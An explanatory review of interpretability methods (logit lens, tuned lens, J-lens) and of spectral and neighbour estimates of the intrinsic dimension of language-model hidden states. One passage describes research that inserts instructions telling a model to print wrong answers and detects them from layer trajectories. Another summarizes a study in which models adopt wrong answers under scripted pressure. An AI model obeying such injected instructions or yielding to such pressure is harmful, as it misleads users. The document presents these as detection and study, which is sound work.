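# What language models predict at each layer and how many dimensions their hidden states occupy: two kinds of measure compared

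## What the two kinds of measure look at

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It processes the text through dozens of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for each piece. Researchers can describe these numbers in two ways. They can convert the list at one position into words to see what the model would predict if processing stopped there. Or they can collect lists from many positions, treat each one as a point in space, and estimate how many dimensions the points occupy. Both methods give a value for every layer, so both results can be plotted as curves over the depth of the network, but one curve does not necessarily explain the other.

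### From text to prediction

The model first splits its input into tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*), but other models split text differently. An embedding matrix gives each token a starting vector, and the layers then process these vectors one layer at a time. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, both common in models with seven or eight billion parameters.

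Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention works under a restriction, causal masking: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. Both parts add their output to the existing vector and do not replace it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, build their whole account of the architecture on this running sum, the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes it out as

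h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum of all updates from layers 1 to ℓ

where h(0) is the starting vector and h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for one token position after layer ℓ. Because the layers only add, every hidden state at a position has the same length, and two neighbouring ones differ by exactly what one layer contributed. So any operation that fits the last hidden state will also, mechanically, fit an earlier one.

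Three operations turn the last hidden state into a prediction. The final normalization brings the vector to a standard scale. LayerNorm, the older variant, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights and offsets. Ferrando and colleagues note that models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The unembedding matrix then maps the normalized vector to one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model does this at every position, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 predictions, but only the last determines the next token of a reply.

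Suppose the vocabulary had just three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The entropy of this distribution,

H = −Σ p log p,

is 0.83 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and log 3, about 1.10, if all three were equally likely. Surprisal depends on which token actually came next: it is −log 0.67, or 0.41, for the first token and 2.41 for the third. Entropy is the surprisal one would expect if the text followed the model's own probabilities, and one can compute it without knowing how the text continues. On long texts the two nearly coincide. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, averaged both over each of 2,244 prompts in Llama 3 8B and found them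 approximately equal.

### One state or a set of states

A prediction readout applies some version of this last step to a single hidden state from an earlier layer, producing a full distribution over tokens. The simplest is the logit lens, which uses the model's own final normalization and unembedding matrix unchanged. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, define lens methods in general as maps from intermediate activations to the output vocabulary. Researchers usually summarize the distribution further. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), for instance, tracks the log probability of the correct token, the entropy, and how much the distribution changes from one layer to the next.

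A dimension measure takes a set of hidden states and returns one number. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) adopts the definition that a set of points has intrinsic dimension d if the points lie, without loss of information, on a d-dimensional surface inside the larger space. For example, each bead on a bent wire has three coordinates in the room, but its distance along the wire is enough to locate it, so the set of beads has intrinsic dimension one.

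A single point has no dimension in any useful sense. It has no neighbours to measure distances to and no spread to divide among directions, so a formula applied to it either breaks down or returns the same trivial value for every point. When a paper reports a dimension for an individual token, the number describes the token's neighbourhood. For example, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) takes the 1,200 nearest neighbours of a token's embedding in GPT-2 medium and counts how many principal components (perpendicular directions, in order of variance) are needed to explain 95% of their variance. Changing the neighbourhood size or threshold changes the absolute values, but the broad trends remain.

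So the phrase "the dimension of layer 12" is incomplete until one knows which states went into the set. Two choices are common:

- **The last-token set** holds one hidden state per text, from its last token, over many texts. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* uses it because the last token of a question is where the model produces its answer. Causal masking supplies a more general reason, since the last position is the only one with access to the entire input.
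- **The prompt-token set** holds the hidden states of all the tokens within one prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues use it because attention operates among exactly these states.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) also uses a hybrid measure, which averages the token vectors of each prompt and compares the averages across prompts. Like the last-token set, this set spans many texts, but an average may not equal the model's hidden state at any position.

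Choosing between last-token sets and prompt-token sets can reverse a result. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated a dimension of around 40 for last-token sets and around 10 for prompt-token sets. When they shuffled the tokens of their 1,024-token prompts, which destroys grammar and sense but keeps every token, the dimension of the prompt-token set rose, most visibly at its peak in the early to middle layers. Earlier work had found that shuffling lowers the dimension of last-token sets, and they found the same in a simplified version of that experiment on their own corpus, with sequences of 20 tokens.

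Their explanation is less convincing than the observation. They attribute the high dimension of last-token sets to the weak semantic relation between unrelated texts, and the fall under shuffling to a further loss of shared content. A weaker relation cannot explain both a higher and a lower dimension without some additional factor. Whatever the explanation, whether scrambled text has higher-dimensional representations in the same model depends on which states one collects.

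### Why "semantic" promises too much

Readouts produce words, so researchers have been quick to call them "semantic". *VISIT* (2023), an early tool for viewing hidden states through the vocabulary, has "semantic information flow" in its subtitle. The label is appealing because a list of words is much easier to interpret than a dimension of 14.

But tokens do not match meanings one to one, and many concepts have no token of their own. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a readout based on average derivatives, the J-lens, acknowledges that the basic method identifies only concepts that correspond to single tokens. A human reader has to infer the others. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held with philosophy graduate students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and applied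 the logit lens. "Steward" ranked high at several middle layers, and "co" ranked first at the final layer. This was presumably the start of "copilot", but the readout contains only the two letters. A single token can also have several meanings. If "bank" ranks first, the ranking does not show whether the hidden state encodes a river bank or a financial one.

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B the German numbers from one to seven and decoded every layer. The middle layers gave mostly English tokens, and the correct German ones emerged only later. Two explanations are equally possible. The model may translate into English and back, or the middle layers may encode a number in no particular language, and the English token scores highest because the unembedding matrix was trained mostly on English text. The readout alone cannot show which explanation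 is right. A high rank also does not show that the model relies on the decoded content. As Lincroft and colleagues point out, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and they may depend on information that never reaches the top of the list.

*Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies the label "semantic" to a dimension measure too, treating effective rank as a measure of "semantic diversity". It explicitly assumes that linear functions can approximately recover semantic properties from hidden states. If that is right, more directions in use may well mean more distinct content. The semantic interpretation depends entirely on this assumption, because the formula for effective rank does not involve words.

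### Two entropies

The word "entropy" causes confusion in this literature because both kinds of measure include a quantity with that name. Prediction entropy, used in the three-token example, is the uncertainty of a distribution over tokens, while matrix entropy is a measure of how many dimensions the hidden states occupy.

To compute the matrix entropy, one stacks N hidden states as the rows of a matrix Z and forms ZZᵀ, the table of all dot products between them. The eigenvalues of this table give the amount of the states' total squared length that lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares that are never negative and add up to one. The entropy formula can therefore be applied to these shares as if they were probabilities, although they involve no randomness and no tokens. Shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give a matrix entropy of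 0.83, the same value that expressed uncertainty among three tokens in the earlier example. Here it means that the states spread unevenly over three directions, about as widely as if they used 2.3 directions equally (2.3 is the exponential of 0.83).

The two measures also have different maximums. Prediction entropy can reach the logarithm of the vocabulary size, while matrix entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states or of the vector length, whichever is smaller. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens in a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, the limit on matrix entropy is 6.93.

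Authors rarely mark the distinction in their terms:

| Term | Source | What the entropy is taken over | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded-distribution entropy | *Variable-Width Transformers* | Token probabilities at a given layer | Prediction entropy |
| Contextual entropy | Viswanathan and colleagues | Token probabilities at the output | Prediction entropy |
| Prompt entropy | Skean and colleagues | Eigenvalue shares, tokens of one prompt | Matrix entropy |
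| Dataset entropy | Skean and colleagues | Eigenvalue shares, one average vector per prompt | Matrix entropy |

*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports that the "per-layer entropy" of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts high, drops sharply, and then climbs to a peak around layer 27. The paper measured matrix entropy, so the peak means that the hidden states spread over more directions there. It does not show how certain the predictions are, but a reader who mistook it for prediction entropy would conclude that the model becomes less certain of the next token as it nears the output.

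### The other "intrinsic dimension"

A separate line of research uses the term "intrinsic dimension" for a property of training. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) asked how many numbers one must adjust to teach a pretrained model a new task. They froze the original weights, trained only d new numbers, and used a fixed random projection to spread those numbers over all the model's weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. For example, if ordinary fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, about 200 numbers were enough on MRPC, a task of recognizing paraphrases.

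This figure depends on both the model and the task. Measuring it does not involve collecting hidden states, and it does not give a separate value for each layer. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that larger models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension in this sense, meaning they need fewer adjustments, but this does not imply that their hidden states occupy fewer dimensions. The usage is still current. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares styles of written reasoning by varying the number of trainable parameters in Gemma-3 models. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) extends the general finding to reinforcement learning, where updates of less than a kilobyte often perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning.

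### The question between the two curves

The geometry of hidden states and the predictions decoded from them can change in opposite directions across layers, even though the predictions are a function of the states. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compared the hidden states of the same word in different contexts, in three models from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-32B. The median cosine distance between the states rose from 0.48 in the early layers to 0.55 in the middle layers, then fell back to 0.48 in the late layers, while the distance between the decoded logits kept growing to the end. The study does not settle how dimension behaves, because the distance between two states is not a measure of dimension. It remains unclear what a change in one measure between two layers implies about the other measure, or about what the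 model is doing.

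## Decoding a prediction from an intermediate layer

In normal use, a model decodes only its last hidden state. Anyone who wants to decode an earlier one has to put something in place of the layers that have not run yet. In a model with L layers, the last state is

h(L) = h(ℓ) + the sum of all updates from layers ℓ+1 to L

and at layer ℓ the whole sum is missing. The logit lens sets it to zero. The tuned lens uses a trained approximation, and the J-lens uses an average of how the later layers respond to small changes. The choice matters so much that the three lenses can put different words at the top of the list for the same hidden state.

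### The logit lens

The logit lens is the model's own last step, applied early:

logit lens = softmax(U · norm(h(ℓ)))

where U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalization. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, a blog post, tried it on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The input was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later ones gave words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses. After "GPT-3, an", where the text continues with "autoregressive", early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175" an early guess was "million", and the model then settled on a comma, although the correct word was "billion". The readout approaches whatever the model will output, right or wrong.

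Setting the missing updates to zero treats the state as if it were already in the form that the last layer produces. Two features of these networks partly justify this. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning unless changing them helps reduce the training loss. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These features don't guarantee that intermediate states can be decoded this way. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, and its intermediate states would then decode to nonsense.

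### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, identified two reasons why zero is a poor substitute. Later layers may add roughly the same vector to every state. The final normalization and unembedding then always receive states that include this vector, and a state without it is unlike anything they normally process. The directions in which states vary also drift with depth, so a direction may have one role at layer 10 and another at layer 30. The tuned lens has one correction for each problem:

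tuned lens = softmax(U · norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

The matrix A(ℓ) converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the last layer, and the vector b(ℓ) adds a constant. Training runs the frozen model on ordinary text and adjusts A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) until the decoded distribution is as close as possible to the model's final output. It starts with A(ℓ) as the identity and takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens.

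Because the unembedding matrix stays fixed, the number of new parameters is modest. For vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000, A(ℓ) has about 17 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix for the layer would have about 205 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding matrix took longer and often gave worse predictions.

This method uses one fixed map, whatever the text, to approximate everything the later layers do. Because attention responds to context, the map captures only what those layers do on average. A map trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with little loss. In Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the loss was lower when the covariance matrices of the two layers were more similar (rank correlation −0.78). The quality of a readout therefore depends on the geometry of the hidden states, even though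 its output is a list of words.

### The J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, takes a different approach. Suppose one nudges a single number in h(ℓ) and records how much each number in the final state moves. The table of all these rates of change is a Jacobian matrix. For a single prompt, it mixes the general effect of a direction with whatever that prompt happens to make of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, over all starting positions t, and over the final states at the same position and all later ones:

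J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

J-lens = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

If J(ℓ) is the identity, the method reduces to the logit lens. It assumes that the later layers respond to small changes roughly linearly and similarly across contexts. Because the method also averages over later positions, a high-ranking token is one that the state would, on average over contexts, make more likely now or later, and not necessarily the model's prediction for the next position.

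To see how the lenses differ, suppose the hidden state is a single number h and the skipped layers turn it into 3h + 5, so that 2 becomes 11. The logit lens decodes 2, the J-lens decodes 6, and a perfectly trained tuned lens decodes 11. The tuned lens forecasts the output best, but the 5 in its forecast is the same for every input and so contains no information about this particular state.

In one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers a question with "red", with Mars as an intermediate step. The J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases. The logit lens gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and never ranks "Mars" first. The J-lens shows a similar sequence when Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7: "21" ranks first at around 71%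 of the depth, "42" about eight percentage points deeper, and "49" only in the final layers.

Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered these words best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two of the sets. A lens that forecasts the output does badly on this test because the output is, by design, the wrong answer. The tuned lens, however, matches the model's final distribution best at every depth. The J-lens matches it less closely than the logit lens does through most of the network, so it is poorly suited to forecasting what the model will predict.

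An outside test on open models gave mixed results. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Scripted participants then insisted on a wrong answer, and some models adopted it. Ni and Zou measured how often the correct intermediate, here Spain, was still among the top 100 tokens decoded from layers they had chosen in advance, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated control.

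| Model | J-lens, rate above control | Logit lens, rate above control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the J-lens figure was only 0.03. Ni and Zou's choice of layers also favoured the J-lens in Llama and Qwen3.6-27B, because they selected layers where it had already beaten the logit lens on separate data. The gap also partly reflects the cut-off at 100. Without the cut-off, the logit lens also ranked the correct intermediate above the control, about as clearly as the J-lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly more clearly in Gemma. In these two models both lenses detected the concept, but the J-lens made it more prominent.

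### The J-space

The J-lens assigns every token a direction in the space of hidden states, namely the token's row in the matrix U · J(ℓ). There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions typically span the whole space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many directions can be combined. They define the J-space as the set of all weighted sums of k J-lens directions, with no negative weights, where k is usually at most 25. This set is a union of many cones, one for each choice of k tokens, rather than a flat subspace. An algorithm splits a state into a nearby point in the J-space and a remainder, which counts as lying outside the J-space.

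To arrive at the limit of 25, the authors added J-lens directions to their approximation of a state at each layer until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. They could add almost none through the first third of the network, after which the median rose to a plateau of around 25. The resulting approximation explains little of the states' variance, at most 10% after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

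Other evidence also suggests that this small part is special. Between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, neighbouring positions tend to share the same top token, as would be expected if the token reflected a topic rather than a guess at the next word. In the same range, feedforward networks amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but amplify the output directions of individual neurons no more than random ones. Swapping the J-space part of a concept also changes what the model reports far more often than swapping the rest.

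The 10% figure depends on k, which the authors call somewhat arbitrary, and an approximation built from 25 directions in a space of thousands is unlikely to explain most of the variance. A direction can also vary greatly and matter little, so variance doesn't measure information. But dimension measures based on covariance weight each direction by its variance, so the low figure means they respond mostly to the part of the state outside the J-space. The words in a J-lens readout could change completely while the effective rank of the same states barely changed.

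### From a distribution to a single number

To plot a readout as a curve, we have to reduce each distribution to a number. In the earlier three-token example, the final probabilities of tokens A, B and C are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A middle layer might swap the first two, giving A 0.24 and B 0.67.

- **Entropy** is 0.83 at both layers, because it does not register that the favourite has changed.
- **The rank of the final token** is the place that the model's eventual first choice holds in the intermediate list. Here A is in second place.
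- **KL divergence** measures how far the intermediate distribution q is from the final distribution p. Its formula is Σ p log(p/q), which gives 0.44 for these figures with natural logarithms. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.
- **Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that two lists have in common. For k = 1 it is 0 here, and for k = 2 it is 1.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the choice of reference can change the conclusion. nostalgebraist first measured each layer against the final output, saw a huge jump after the first layer followed by smooth progress, and concluded that GPT-2 discards its input immediately. Readers suggested measuring against the input instead. The jump was then far smaller, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, which is low but much higher than one would expect if the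 layers had erased it.

The way predictions change across layers can also help detect manipulated prompts. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with an inserted instruction to print a wrong answer, and recorded the tuned-lens probability of each option at every layer. An outlier detector using these trajectories separated normal prompts from manipulated ones almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. A baseline that ignores the vocabulary and measures how far a middle-layer state lies from the usual ones did as well or better on eight of the nine. Decoding into words therefore gave little advantage over the geometry of a single layer for detecting these prompts.

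### Settling layers

The entire curve can be reduced to one layer, the depth at which the prediction settles. Belrose and colleagues define this prediction depth strictly, as the layer after which the top token no longer changes. To test the measure, they compared it with how late in training the model had settled on its answer to each question, which indicates the question's difficulty. With the tuned lens, predictions tended to settle at later layers for questions learned later, on all 11 tasks for which they report correlations. With the logit lens, the correlation was weaker on eight of the tasks and negative on two. On QQP, which tests recognition of duplicate questions, it was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens, so the choice of lens can reverse the apparent relation between depth and difficulty.

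*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) uses the logit lens with looser thresholds. One marks the layer where the KL divergence from the final output drops below half its maximum. The other marks the first layer where the top-5 overlap with the final output exceeds 0.3, an average of 1.5 shared tokens out of five. Another measure, which involves no decoding, compares the direction of each layer's update with the direction of the existing state and marks the point where updates switch from cancelling that state to reinforcing it.

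For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Hu and colleagues report the following layers, with the fraction of total depth in brackets:

| Model size | Layers | Updates start to reinforce | KL below half its maximum | Top-5 overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 22 (0.82) | 23 (0.86) |
| 7B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
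| 14B | 48 | 32 (0.69) | 41 (0.88) | 45 (0.96) |
| 32B | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 58 (0.92) | 60 (0.95) |

They conclude that larger models use more layers before the transition, but about the same fraction of their depth. They also conclude that models trained to write long chains of reasoning do not settle later than the models they derive from. By the KL criterion, the 32B reasoning model settles at layer 55 on GSM8K and its base model at layer 57. Nor do models use more depth on harder problems. By the same criterion, the 32B base model settles at layer 60 on everyday sentence completion, 57 on grade-school mathematics and 59 on competition mathematics. They infer that current models underuse their layers and that better reasoning comes from longer text rather than deeper processing of each token.

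The readouts support the comparisons better than they support the inference that layers are underused. Both logit-lens thresholds are lenient, yet most models reach them only at 85% to 97% of the depth, which is little evidence of idle layers. The main evidence for underuse is the direction of the updates and the finding that skipping a layer in the second half disturbs later computation much less than skipping one in the first half. The fraction of depth also varies somewhat between models. On the sentence-completion task, the 1.5B base model meets the KL criterion at 0.75 of its depth and the 32B one at 0.95.

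Half the maximum is also an unreliable threshold because it depends on the worst layer. If the first layer's decoded prediction is very far from the final output, the next layer's KL divergence can be less than half as large even though its prediction is still far off. A similar effect may explain why a 1.5B reasoning model settles at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layer 20 on the easier task and layer 24 on the harder one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. A late settling layer may also mean only that the logit lens cannot decode the earlier layers.

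### When the readout fails

The best-documented failures of the logit lens date from 2023 and concern models that are now old. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probabilities decoded at each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B over a large body of text and compared them with the averages at the output. An unbiased readout would give every token the same average at both, but the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A gap of 4 bits means that, on a geometric average, tokens received a sixteenth of the probability they should have had, while others that the model rarely outputs received far too much. The gap between the final outputs of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models was 0.0068 bits.

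With a bias this large, one can partly predict the change from one layer to the next without seeing the text. A rational reasoner should not be able to foresee the direction of its own revisions, so this predictability undermines the popular description of a trajectory as a belief that the model revises as evidence comes in.

The logit lens failed differently in BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the top token at more than half of the layers was often the input token instead of a plausible continuation. These two results don't rule out using the logit lens on current models. Gurnee and colleagues call it quite useful in practice and found that it recovers much of what the J-lens does, though less reliably in the earlier layers.

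A readout can also fail to show information that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue passages that were broken into short lines. The model broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have kept some record of line length, yet number tokens were practically absent from the J-lens. When they asked the model for the length of a line rather than to continue the passage, numbers appeared at many positions. Later layers can use any direction in the state, including those a readout leaves out by checking only one direction per token.

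The J-lens also works poorly in roughly the first third of the network. Its readouts there are mostly noise, and its directions collapse into a low-dimensional part of the space, so they cannot distinguish much. (This is the dimension of the lens directions, not of the hidden states.) Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether early layers hold nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to find it.

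### Does a trained lens compute the answer itself?

The tuned lens avoids most of the bias, but because it is trained to match the final output, it may learn to perform part of the later layers' computation. An answer that appears at layer 12 may then come from the lens rather than the model.

Belrose and colleagues give three replies. First, they train the lens to match the model's own output rather than the correct answers, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. Second, the lens is only a matrix and an offset, which is much too simple to carry out several steps of reasoning. Third, interventions show that directions important to the lens tend to be important to the model.

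The first reply shows that the lens need not add knowledge the model lacks, but the objection is about timing. Training a lens on the final output rewards it for producing that output as early as possible, by any shortcut the state allows. In the Mars example, an early state may encode only that the answer will be a colour, and a lens could then give "red" because red is the most likely colour. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the early answers in this way. One could test this by asking about a blue planet. If the lens reads the answer from the state, it should give "blue" at the same depth where it gave "red" for Mars. If it relies only on the type of answer, it should still give "red" at that depth and switch to "blue" later.

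They also found a more basic problem in the earliest third of the network, where the matrix A(ℓ) is practically the identity. When they removed the offset b(ℓ) there, the tuned lens became almost indistinguishable from the logit lens, so almost all of its advantage came from adding the same vector to every state. This improves predictions because the best guess without any information is the model's average output, but the vector carries no information about the state.

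When the tuned lens shows the answer at an early layer, a simple map can predict the output from that layer, but the model may not have arrived at the answer yet. The J-lens has a similar problem because it uses an average derivative of the later layers, which contains some of what those layers do. If they usually turn "spider" into "8", the direction labelled "spider" could include some of that conversion. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concept or the answer. Swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the two directions are largely separate.

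### English words in other languages

The German numbers that decoded to English words in Llama 3 8B could not show whether the model translates through English or the lens merely supplies an English label. The J-lens paper gives stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers, the J-lens ranked the English words "big" and "bigger" highly alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"). The model therefore used the English-labelled directions to produce its Chinese answer.

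The paper tentatively concludes that the model in a sense "thinks in English". The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the model uses a particular direction, because the label "big" for that direction comes from the lens. The word "Chinese" also appeared in the readout, which is equally consistent with an English thought that has yet to be translated and with a language-neutral concept that has a separate marker for the output language.

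In another experiment in the paper, the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Writing in a language evidently does not depend on the word for that language in the readout.

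We would expect English labels even from a model without a preferred language, because the J-lens labels each direction with the tokens that the direction promotes on average over a body of text. If most of that text is English, as is likely for a sample resembling training data, a direction that means "big" in every language will mostly promote the English word. Recomputing the average over Chinese text would help test this explanation. If the same direction were then labeled 大, the English label would reflect the choice of texts rather than the language of the computation.

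## Estimating the dimension of a set of hidden states

Researchers estimate the dimension of a set of hidden states in two main ways. Spectral measures divide the variance of the whole set among perpendicular directions and estimate how many directions have a substantial share. Neighbour measures use only the distances from each state to the few states closest to it. On one set of text embeddings, a spectral measure gave 158 and a neighbour measure gave 10.6, and both figures may be correct.

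### Spectral measures

Given N hidden states, each a list of d numbers, we subtract their average from each one and compute the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of coordinates varies together across the set. Its eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂, …, are the variances along the principal components. As before, dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives its share p.

Suppose one direction has variance 10 and nine others have variance 1. The largest share of the total variance is 10/19, or 0.53, and the other nine are 0.05 each. The common measures summarize these shares differently, as the third column shows. In the last column, the largest variance is 1,000 instead of 10.

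| Measure | Formula | One 10, nine 1s | One 1,000, nine 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix entropy | −Σ p log p | 1.73 | 0.07 |
| Effective rank | exp(matrix entropy) | 5.7 | 1.07 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 3.3 | 1.02 |
| Stable rank | Σλ / largest λ | 1.9 | 1.01 |

Ten equal variances would give 10 for every measure except matrix entropy, which would be log 10, or 2.30. The participation ratio is also the inverse of the probability that two units of variance picked at random lie along the same direction. That probability is the sum of the squared shares, here 0.30.

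The participation ratio squares the shares, which gives large ones more weight, so it never exceeds the effective rank. The stable rank depends only on the largest share and never exceeds the participation ratio. An effective rank of 5.7 in one paper and a participation ratio of 3.3 in another may therefore describe identical states. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* by computing all three measures on the same stored hidden states of a small web-browsing model.

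Nine of the ten variances are the same in both columns of the table, yet every estimate of dimension drops to almost one in the second. Spectral measures depend on how evenly the variance is distributed, so a single dominant direction can bring the estimate close to one even when the states still vary along many others.

Subtracting the average also affects the estimate. Matrix entropy, as introduced earlier, uses the table of dot products ZZᵀ without this step. Suppose a set has variance 1 in each of ten directions, and all its states share an additional vector of squared length 90 in an eleventh. Centring removes the shared vector, and the participation ratio is 10. Without centring, the shared vector accounts for 90% of the total squared length, and the ratio is 1.2. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) lists properties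 that any sensible estimator should have. One is that moving the whole set should not change the result, a requirement that uncentred measures fail.

### Neighbour measures

Neighbour measures estimate dimension from how quickly the number of points inside a ball around a given point grows with the ball's radius. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius doubles the number inside. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d. The correlation dimension, an older estimator, is the slope of a log-log plot of the number of pairs of points within each distance against that distance. The estimators now common in work on language models use ratios of distances instead.

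*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) introduced TwoNN, which needs just two distances per point: r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the next nearest. Suppose the density of points is uniform out to r₂. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within a smaller radius r₂/x equals the ratio of the two volumes, (1/x)^d. So the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds x with probability

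P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

The density has cancelled out, so we don't need to know it. The logarithm of μ is therefore 1/d on average. For four points with ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.08, the logarithms sum to 0.403, and the estimate is 4/0.403, or about 9.9. Ratios this close to one indicate a high dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so the nearest neighbour is usually almost as far away as the second nearest.

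Hadfield describes a version that fits a line instead. It sorts the ratios, estimates the fraction F of ratios at or below each one, and plots −log(1 − F) against log μ. The slope of the best line through the origin is the dimension. For the same four points, the slope is about 11.5 after dropping the largest ratio, for which 1 − F is zero. Four points are too few to choose between 9.9 and 11.5. With N independent ratios, the standard error is roughly 1/√N of the estimate, or 3% for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Ratios from tokens that share neighbours aren't fully independent, though. The plot also helps check the assumptions, which do not hold if the points clearly depart from a line.

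Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, had earlier used the assumption of locally uniform density with more neighbours. If T_j(x) is the distance from a point x to its j-th nearest neighbour, their estimate at that point is

m(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log( T_k(x) / T_j(x) ) ]^(−1), with the sum over j from 1 to k−1

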